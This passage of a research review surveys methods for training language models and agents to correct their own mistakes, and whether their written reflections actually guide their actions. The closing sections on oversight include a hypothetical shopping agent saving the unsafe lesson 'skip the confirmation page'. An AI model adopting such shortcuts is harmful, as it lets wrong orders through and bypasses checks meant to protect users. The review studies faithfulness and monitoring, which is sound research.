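On MATH, training changed the model's second attempt from 11.2 points worse than its first to 4.4 points better. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The programming results are better evidence that the model learned to correct its mistakes, because most of the 9-point improvement there came from fixing more wrong programs.

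Removing either part of the method reduced the gain between attempts on MATH, from 4.4 points to 2.2 without Stage I and to 2.6 without the bonus. With 500 test problems, each reduction is about ten answers. A model trained only to answer once had the best first attempts, at 61.8%, but its accuracy dropped to 59.4% when it was asked to revise.

Several later papers accept this diagnosis. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) cites it as the reason for using GRPO to train self-correction in a model that writes code to reproduce charts. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) goes further and credits earlier work with showing that reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning, makes self-correction usable. These papers interpret the earlier results but do not replicate them.

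SCoRe does not work for every model. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) tried it on two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and with the KL penalty, the reward quickly fell to zero. Before training, 99% of the smaller model's wrong second answers were unchanged from its first, so there were probably few corrections to reward. The paper's alternative, CoCoS, uses a progressive reward and trained more stably.

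Other work suggests that fine-tuning can teach revision. *Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) alternated between collecting a model's failed attempts and fine-tuning it to improve on them. Its Llama and Mistral models gave better answers over successive turns. Kumar and colleagues reply that this method relied mostly on a teacher's corrections, and that the version without a teacher improved little. Cloning alone was also enough for agents to benefit from the recovery runs in CUA-Recovery, some of which a more capable model had written. Fine-tuning therefore seems to fail most clearly when a model imitates a fixed set of its own corrections.

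### Whether DPO avoids these failures

DPO does not itself prevent distribution shift. Fixed preference pairs go out of date just as cloning examples do. ReVISE reduces the problem by collecting wrong answers from the model it is about to train, and SVSR does so by collecting new ones during training. Qian and colleagues report that semi-online DPO worked better than offline DPO, but give no scores for the latter.

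Correction pairs help prevent collapse because the wrong answer is already in the context. The model cannot lower the loss on such a pair by giving a better first answer, so it has to favour correcting over stopping. Stage I of SCoRe has a similar effect because it keeps first answers largely unchanged.

But the model can satisfy the loss without learning to revise well. After a wrong answer w to problem x, the margin for ReVISE's second-stage pair is

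M = β{Δ log π(revise | x, w) + Δ log π(y | x, w, revise) − Δ log π(stop | x, w)}

where y is the right solution and Δ is the change from the reference model. Only the middle term depends on the content of the revision. Suppose the probability of stopping falls from 0.9 to 0.001 and the probability of revising rises from 0.1 to 0.999. With β = 0.1, the margin is then 0.91 and the DPO loss has halved, even if the right solution is no more likely than before. DPO can therefore teach the model when to revise while leaving the cloning term to teach it how. No rejected item contains a bad revision, so the pairs do not contrast good revisions with bad ones.

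*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) tests pairs that come closer to comparing two ways of continuing after a mistake. Its method, SFS-DPO, first uses an existing technique called Step-DPO to train a model to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. In the second stage, both continuations start just after a wrong step. The preferred one flags the error and gives the right step, while the rejected one carries on with the flawed solution. In a variant, GPT-4o adds an explanation of the error.

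| Average change across seven models | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO only | +0.9 points | +0.3 points |
| SFS-DPO | +1.1 points | +0.7 points |
| SFS-DPO with explanations | +1.4 points | +0.9 points |

Most of the gain on MATH comes from the first stage, which trains the model to avoid wrong steps. The correction pairs add 0.2 points on MATH and 0.4 on GSM8K. They add about 2.5 points on a set of undergraduate science questions, but that set has only 272 questions.

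Training on correction pairs alone did not help, since learning to prefer a correction is of little use to a model that cannot write the right step. Without the first stage, Qwen2-7B scored 53.1% on MATH, compared with 53.9% before any of this training. An instruction-tuned version also finished below its starting point.

The same paper compares SFS-DPO with two earlier methods, LEMMA and S²R, on Llama-3.1-8B. SFS-DPO flagged fewer wrong steps (33%, against 50% and 55%) but scored higher on MATH (51.0%, against 48.5% and 48.7%). The untrained model scored 50.4%, higher than both earlier methods. The paper suggests that these methods taught the model to follow a correction template whether or not there was an error, which would be a different kind of collapse, into correcting too much. The results fit this explanation, but the paper does not report how often each model "corrected" a right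 step.

DPO can thus train a model that does revise its work, provided that some pairs start from wrong work and others from right work. The evidence that it improves the revisions themselves is weaker. Only SVSR reports both how often revision fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones, and none of these studies compares DPO with SCoRe on the same model.

### Confidence after DPO

A model that decides when to revise needs to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on data from the same seven tests. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability of its chosen option. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes". Calibration error is the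 average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC, all seven tests | AUROC, GSM8K | AUROC, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.773 | 0.812 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.897 | 0.876 |
| GRPO | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.799 | 0.811 |
| DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.629 | 0.811 |

Xie, Liu and Yao conclude that DPO makes confidence less reliable. Calibration error fell, which they attribute to higher accuracy, but the model became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The last column, calculated from their results, shows that this decline came entirely from GSM8K.

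In the GSM8K pairs, the preferred item was a correct solution and the rejected item was an empty string, which teaches the model to answer rather than to tell a good solution from a bad one. This may not fully explain the decline. The pairs for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, also used empty strings, yet AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.829 to 0.851 when the model answered without documents. The separate pairs that trained the yes-or-no judgement did use actual wrong labels. Repeating the experiment with wrong solutions as the rejected items would show how much of the decline is due to DPO itself.

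Supervised fine-tuning succeeded more clearly, which supports ReVISE's choice to keep a cloning term when training the decision to stop. Graded confidence also gives developers more control. In a related experiment, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. With the original model, whose confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased them from 2% to 84%. A threshold for revising would presumably work the same way.

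### From single answers to agents

An agent gets feedback from its environment, but not about every mistake. If it picks up a tomato instead of an egg, for example, the environment returns a normal reply. The agent is then in nearly the same position as a model revising without feedback, so the results above are most relevant to errors of this kind.

Feedback does not remove distribution shift or collapse either. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trains a model to repair programs using the error messages from failed tests. The failures come from the model's own recent attempts, but the paper still interprets its results in terms of these two failure modes because it teaches the repairs by supervised fine-tuning.

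Distribution shift is likely to be worse for agents. Changing one action leads to different observations and then to different mistakes, so stored failures go out of date faster than stored answers. Agent-R addresses this by collecting data in repeated rounds. Agents can also undergo a version of collapse, in which they earn more reward by making fewer mistakes without learning to recover. ReTerm-GRPO's recovery tasks prevent this.

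ReVISE's form of correction transfers less easily to agents. After the revision marker, its model writes a complete new solution, and the first attempt has no further effect. An agent that has picked up the wrong object or sent an email must deal with the consequences, so its preference pairs need to start from the actual state after the mistake.

Agents also need the equivalent of ReVISE's "stop" pairs and EVOLVE's second term. When the agent is correctly holding the egg, the preferred action would be to carry on and the rejected one to put the egg back. Without such pairs, training on repairs could teach the agent to undo good work. Even rare needless corrections add up, because the agent can make one at every step. If it wrongly "corrects" 2% of its good actions, a run of 15 good actions has a 26% chance of containing at least one needless correction. Many of these would waste only a few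 turns, but some, such as cancelling a correct order, may be hard to reverse.

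## Whether written reflection guides what the agent does

Suppose the household agent picks up a tomato instead of an egg, writes "I took the wrong object", puts the tomato back and finds the egg. We can't tell from the record of the run whether writing that sentence had any effect on the repair. So this may not be self-reflection, where a diagnosis changes what the agent does next, even though it looks like it.

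### Three explanations and what they predict

The written diagnosis that the object was wrong may have made the agent more likely to put it back. The agent may instead have chosen again among its usual actions and done better by luck. Or the environment's reply, "You pick up the tomato", may have already determined the agent's next action, so that the diagnosis had no effect on it.

An agent's reasoning is text, so an experimenter can edit it and let the agent continue from there.

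| Change to the reflection | If the diagnosis guides the repair | If the agent is just trying again | If the text is commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The agent repairs less often | No change, provided the agent still gets another try | No change |
| Replace it with a false diagnosis | The agent "repairs" the wrong thing | No change | No change |
| Move it to a new task | It helps if the same cause recurs and may hurt if not | It helps no more than an extra attempt | No change |

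The agent may just be trying again, or its reflection may be commentary on a repair it would have chosen anyway. Both explanations predict the same results here, but sampling the next command many times without the reflection can distinguish them. The commands should vary about as much as in a fresh attempt if the agent is just trying again, while the agent should choose the repair almost every time if the reflection is commentary.

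Deleting the reflection also removes the extra computation the model performs while writing it. A fair test therefore replaces the reflection with neutral text of the same length.

### Deleting and falsifying written lessons

The tests closest to this design edit lessons an agent carries over from earlier runs. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four systems that store experience as text and leave the model's weights unchanged. The stored text includes full records of successful runs, short written lessons, or both. The researchers blanked the lessons, corrupted key details, or replaced the lessons with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols. They also blanked the full records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks.

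Blanking or replacing the full records lowered success sharply on most tasks, but changing the lessons usually made little difference, even for larger models. In ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons, removing the whole lessons section lowered success on all four groups of tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, but corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons and meaningless symbols worked almost as well as the real lessons. The agent seems to have benefited from having text there, whatever its content.

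This is strong evidence against assuming that an agent follows its own advice, but the average could also stay unchanged if lessons helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Zhao and colleagues also examined tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, the lessons had distracted the agent from its goal in 62–79% of these failures, depending on the website, so their content sometimes did change what the agent did, for the worse.

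Lessons also have little to add on some tasks. On 100 questions from a test that requires combining several facts, one agent answered 62 correctly with its stored experience intact and 63 to 65 after each kind of edit. Editing the full records made no more difference than editing the lessons, presumably because the model already knew most of the facts.

A diagnosis the agent writes during the current run, such as "I took the wrong object", may influence it more than a stored lesson. When the researchers estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the model's output, lessons contributed little in any layer, while the current run contributed most in the later layers. Applying the same edits to these diagnoses would show whether the agent uses them.

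### Revision as a fresh attempt

A model that revises its answer should do better than one that answers the question again without seeing its first attempt. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, ran this comparison ten times for each of five models. In MalAlgoQA, the model chooses which of four explanations best fits a given answer to a mathematics question. In TISER, it answers questions about the order of events, and in the IMDb task, it guesses a film reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. Each cell in the table below gives the result for a fresh answer, then for a revised one.

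| Model | MalAlgoQA accuracy | TISER accuracy | IMDb squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 73.8% → 74.2% | 47.1% → 47.5% | 1.75 → 1.88 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 76.7% → 76.2% | 49.4% → 49.0% | 1.97 → 2.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% → 80.9% | 53.0% → 54.8% | 1.59 → 2.05 |
| GPT-4o | 79.4% → 79.2% | 52.6% → 52.8% | 1.74 → 2.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% → 95.4% | 54.0% → 53.6% | 1.81 → 1.96 |

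On the first two tasks, seeing the earlier answer made almost no difference. Tao and colleagues write that revision never did significantly better than a fresh answer, but their figures contain one exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on TISER. On film ratings, revision made every model worse. Part of that loss came from a prompt that asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. The loss was smaller with a more neutral prompt that told the model to revise only if it found a specific error.

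Human revisers, crowdworkers without special expertise, improved on all three tasks. Their average accuracy rose from 83% to 88% on MalAlgoQA and from 38.2% to 40.0% on TISER, and their squared error on film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00. They changed their answers less often than the models did, but more of their changes helped. The researchers report the fresh-answer control only for the models, so some of the human gain may come from spending more time on the question.

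The models did change wrong answers more often than right ones on MalAlgoQA, by a factor of about 3 to 21. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that models can detect their errors, but trying again would produce the same pattern. In the earlier formula, Δ = (1 − A₁)f − A₁b, a revision that leaves accuracy unchanged has Δ = 0, and therefore

f/b = A₁/(1 − A₁)

The models' first-attempt accuracy ranged from 75% to 95%, so the formula gives ratios from 3 to 18 even without any error detection. Changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the measured ratio further, because models give most of their wrong answers to questions on which they have low confidence, and a new answer to such a question is more likely to differ.

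In another test, the researchers told each model whether its first answer was right, but this was often not enough for the model to correct a wrong one. A model that ruled out its wrong answer and guessed among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers, Claude 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, but Mistral and Llama corrected only about 17%.

Newer models did not revise better on this task. GPT-5-mini's accuracy went from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%.

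Revision can improve a model's answers even without outside information. A mathematics question already determines its answer, so further work on it can help, and the model that Kumar and colleagues trained with SCoRe did improve its answers without any feedback between attempts. Tao and colleagues' conclusion that revision cannot reduce a model's uncertainty about the answer without outside information is therefore too strong. Agents also get new information after most actions. When the reply names a tomato, the agent has evidence of its mistake that the models in these studies never received.

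### "Aha" passages and later reflection

Models trained to reason at length often write "wait" or check an answer they have already reached. Kang, Deng and colleagues (*First Try Matters*, 2025) analysed 3,427 solutions from each of eight such models on five mathematics benchmarks. They marked every point where a solution reached a possible answer and treated the text between one answer and the next as a reflection.

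Over 90% of reflections left the answer as it was. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer took up 17–48% of each solution but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. These figures exclude mistakes that a model catches before its first answer, so the models may correct themselves more often than this.

When Kang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-8B's later reflections by stopping it at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The later text therefore improves accuracy somewhat, which counts against the view that it is pure commentary. But stopping the model removes both its diagnoses and its chances to try again, so this test cannot separate their effects.

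The same researchers also tested whether training on reflections teaches correction. They cut solutions at different points to make six training sets of equal length, some with many reflections per problem and others with few. Averaged over two models, accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the most reflective set than after training on the least reflective one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later correction for only 0.3.

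In a second experiment, they varied the share of training solutions that contained a real correction, from none to all. The chance that a model followed a wrong answer with a right one stayed at about 5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 4% for Qwen2.5-7B. This resembles the behaviour collapse that Kumar and colleagues observed, because in both cases models learned from text containing corrections without becoming much better at correcting.

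Counting "aha" passages is a poor way to measure correction because a model can write one without improving its answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a change of strategy as an "aha" moment only if it improves performance. *AhaPro* (2026) tracks what happens after the passage and describes findings as "discovered but not adopted" when a model identifies a conflict but fails to revise, or reaches the right answer and then abandons it.

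These passages may still help, since *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) links them to models getting stuck repeating themselves less often on hard problems. This benefit doesn't require a correct diagnosis, because almost any change of direction can break a loop. An agent that keeps trying to open the same locked door might benefit too.

### Signs of reflection before reasoning training

Some reflection is already present after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a version that had learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions. On competition mathematics problems, the pretrained model showed signs of reflection in 0.6% of its responses, and the tuned version showed them in nearly all of its responses.

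The researchers then gave the pretrained model the opening of a tuned model's solution, up to the point where the latter had written "wait". The pretrained model now reflected 18.6% of the time. Later training may therefore change how often a model reflects more than whether it can reflect at all. However, the experiment counted words such as "wait" rather than successful repairs, and the borrowed text may have prompted the model to continue in the same style.

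A second experiment gives more direct evidence on whether the words matter. Zhu and colleagues compared the model's average internal activity just before it wrote "wait" with the average at similar points where it didn't, and used the difference to adjust the model while it worked. This raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 44.8% to 56.8%. Adding the word "wait" to its responses raised accuracy only to 46.0%, although those responses were longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the adjustment raised accuracy from 44.0% to 57.7%, while adding "wait" lowered it to 40.1%.

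The word therefore seems to matter much less than the internal state that usually comes before it. This fits the view that a bare "wait" is commentary, but a sentence that names the wrong object contains more information and could still affect later actions. The adjustment may also have done more than increase reflection, such as making the model work through each step more fully.

### Correct diagnoses and repeated failures

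*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured reflection in agents separately from later behaviour. Its dataset contains 1,821 runs from six kinds of task, including ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and text adventure games, with the main failures annotated. A model had to say whether a run contained a failure, find the steps where it occurred, and explain what went wrong.

Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 correctly judged whether there was a failure about 94–95% of the time, but fewer than 30% of their reflections were correct on all three questions. Wrong diagnoses were the most common problem.

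Huang and colleagues tested whether a past failure changes an agent's later behaviour. They showed the agent a run containing a certain kind of mistake and, after up to nine unrelated runs, placed it in a new run just before the point where a similar mistake had occurred. Agents avoided mistakes in carrying out single steps 48.5% of the time when the reflection on the earlier run was fully correct, and 37.3% of the time when it was not.

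Identifying the right steps did not help by itself. The reported group sizes imply that agents avoided the mistake only about 21% of the time when the reflection identified the right steps but misdiagnosed them, compared with 39.6% when it failed to identify the right steps. The wrong diagnosis may have misled the agents, which would be expected if reflections guide action.

But Huang and colleagues did not assign correct and incorrect reflections at random. Mistakes that are hard to diagnose may also be hard to avoid, and the figures combine tasks with very different avoidance rates. An experiment that gave the same agent either a correct or a false diagnosis of the same failure would show whether the diagnosis affects what the agent does.

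Lessons also transferred poorly. In the text adventures, most methods avoided fewer mistakes when nine unrelated runs separated the lesson from the test than when none did. When the lesson came from a different part of the benchmark, every method that learned from past runs scored below an agent with no memory, at least immediately after the lesson. Huang and colleagues attribute this to lessons that were too specific to the original situation. The lower scores are evidence that the stored text affected behaviour, though not usefully.

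### Training on explanations of worse actions

Explanations can also serve as training data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start with expert runs. At each step, they sample other actions from the agent, carry them out and record what happens. The model then compares these outcomes with the expert's and explains why the expert's action was better. With z for the explanation, a for the expert's action and h for the history so far, the loss is

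L = −[log π(z | u, h) + log π(a | u, h, z)]

The second term trains the agent to choose the expert's action after writing the explanation. The method needs no rewards because it assumes the expert acted well.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning expert runs | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Explanations written without seeing outcomes | 25.0% | 74.2% |
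| DPO, expert's action over the agent's | 53.1% | 82.8% |
| Explanations based on observed outcomes | 58.2% | 85.2% |
| Predicting outcomes, then cloning | 58.6% | 85.9% |

Explanations helped when they drew on what had happened. Other explanations hurt, and the researchers suggest that these contained invented facts.

The last row shows that explanations were not essential on these two tasks, since an agent that learned to predict the results of its actions without them did equally well. Explanations worked better on tasks with longer plans or more constraints. In ScienceWorld, the success rate was 54.7% after cloning, 57.0% with outcome prediction and 68.0% with explanations. In a travel-planning test, the three figures were 17.2%, 25.0% and 32.2%.

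DPO used the same actions but did worse than training on explanations. It became unstable within tens of training steps, and the table reports its best results from before that point. Likelihood displacement may have contributed, since adding a cloning term helped in Chen and Yuille's similar method. Some of the rejected actions may also have been as good as the expert's. Explanations therefore beat this version of DPO, but they might not beat a more stable one.

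All the explanations concern choices at states the expert reached. They teach the agent to reject a bad action before taking it. At test time, the agent can write out why an option is wrong without ever having to undo a mistake.

### Training only on accounts of past attempts

*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) removes the action from the training target. The agent tries to fix a software problem and then writes an account of the attempt, covering an important decision, the evidence for or against it, and any correction. Training raises the probability of this account only, and the attempt stays in the input. The agent doesn't see its old accounts when it faces a new problem, so any benefit must come through the changed weights.

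After 20 updates with the new method, Qwen3.5-4B solved 49.2% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.2%. The same model trained with GRPO solved 48.0% after 40 updates. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the untrained model scored 23.9% and the GRPO model 25.3%. The paper gives the new method's score as 26.8% in one place and 29.0% in another, but both are higher than GRPO's.

Several further tests suggest that the content of the accounts matters:

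- When the prompt asked how the agent could have solved the problem more directly, later attempts were 13% shorter in turns, although nothing in the training penalised length.
- Giving extra weight to the corrections in the accounts raised the solve rate on a set of training problems from 50.6% to 54.4%, or about 24 more successes in 640 attempts.
- After ten updates, 32% of the correct steps in a fixed set of old attempts had become more likely, compared with 21% of the incorrect ones. With GRPO the figures were 44% and 45%.

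The last result is a form of credit assignment, because a written account can single out one decision, unlike GRPO's reward. But another model labeled the steps as correct or incorrect, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Leaving out the final verdict on whether the agent had succeeded gave the same score of 49.2%, probably because the agent's own tests already provided useful evidence.

Light and colleagues also trained the model on single problems that it had originally failed in all 64 attempts. After training, its success rate reached 1.75% on one problem and 3.29% on another. This is weaker evidence of a new ability than it seems, because a model that could already solve a problem 1.75% of the time would fail 64 attempts in a row about a third of the time.

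The study lacks a control that trains the model on accounts matched with the wrong attempts. This would show how much of the gain depends on accurate explanations and how much comes from practice in writing about software. The researchers warn against treating the accounts as faithful descriptions of the model's reasoning.

### A reflector for unseen tasks

*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that written advice can change an agent's behaviour. The researchers kept the acting model fixed and trained a second model, the reflector, to rewrite the actor's instructions. The reflector reads three or five runs, analyses what went wrong, and writes new instructions for later tasks. The actor receives the instructions but not the analysis.

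During training, the actor repeats the same tasks under each new set of instructions, and its average reward becomes the reflector's reward. The reflector trained on four types of ALFWorld task and was tested on the other two.

| Unseen type of task | Runs read | Original instructions | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and place it | 3 | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% |
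| | 5 | 13.3% | 38.8% | 48.0% |
| Place two objects | 3 | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% |
| | 5 | 27.7% | 28.3% | 41.2% |

The actor's weights never changed, so the gains must have come through the text. In one example, the reflector identified that the actor had not found a way to cool an object, and it wrote new instructions suggesting a search for a fridge. None of the reflector's training tasks had involved cooling.

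The comparison with the original instructions unfairly favors the reflectors, because each wrote ten sets of instructions and the table reports the best score on the test tasks. Both reflectors had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fairer. Training clearly helped on the two-object tasks, but the results on the cooling tasks varied so much between repetitions that the difference could be due to chance.

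Reflectors trained in one environment had mixed results in another. Shalev and colleagues trained other reflectors on MiniHack, a set of small grid-based games, and tested them on ALFWorld. The one that read five runs at a time beat the untrained reflector on four of six task types, but the one that read three did worse on all six.

This seems at odds with the finding that agents often ignore written lessons. One difference is that training rewarded the reflector only when its text improved the actor's results, so vague advice earned no reward. Zhao and colleagues tested lessons without such training and suggest that many were too general to guide an action.

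### What an explanation adds to a preference label

In a WebShop example from Zhang and colleagues, the instruction sets a $20 limit, the expert clicks a $15 blue shirt, and the alternative is a $30 red shirt. A preference pair records only that the expert's click was better. Preferring blue shirts, cheaper shirts or shirts within the limit would all fit that label. The written explanation adds that the red shirt exceeds the budget, which gives the agent a reason to choose the red shirt when it costs $12 and the blue one costs $35.

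DPO can still learn the right rule from many pairs in which colour, price and budget vary independently. Training on written explanations can teach the rule from fewer examples, but only if the explanations give the right cause. If an explanation wrongly states that the customer dislikes red, training on it teaches that mistake. The preference label would still be correct, because it depends only on which purchase met the request.

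The two kinds of data can also be combined. Agent-Reflex turns contrasts between successful and failed runs into written rules, and the preference pairs in ParaRecover compare responses that each include a diagnosis. A pair that starts just after a correct diagnosis, such as "I took the wrong object", could teach an agent to act on that diagnosis. The preferred action would be to put the tomato back, and the rejected action would be to take it to the microwave.

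### What a visible correction tells an overseer

When the agent writes "I took the wrong object" and puts the tomato back, we can be fairly sure from its commands and the environment's replies that it changed course. That record doesn't show that the sentence caused the change or that the agent will avoid the mistake next time.

An agent's written acknowledgment of a mistake is also weak evidence that the agent will complete the whole task. In CUA-Recovery, agents that expressed awareness of an earlier mistake completed the task only slightly more often than those that didn't. Agents may also notice mistakes without writing about them, since Duan and colleagues found many recoveries without any visible recognition.

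An overseer who can restore the state can test directly whether the agent's written diagnosis guides its actions. The agent continues from the same state several times each with its own diagnosis, with neutral text, and with a false diagnosis such as "I am in the wrong room". If the false diagnosis sends the agent to another room with the tomato still in its hand, its written reasoning does guide its actions. Such an agent is easier to monitor, but its own wrong diagnoses can also cause it to make mistakes.

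Corrections that an agent saves for later need a separate check. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) warns that many lessons that appear to improve performance contain unsafe shortcuts or apply too broadly. For example, a shopping agent that once lost time on a confirmation page might save the lesson "skip the confirmation page". That could speed up its next ten orders but let a wrong item through in the eleventh. The overseer should therefore test the lesson both on the kind of task that produced it and on tasks where following it would do harm.
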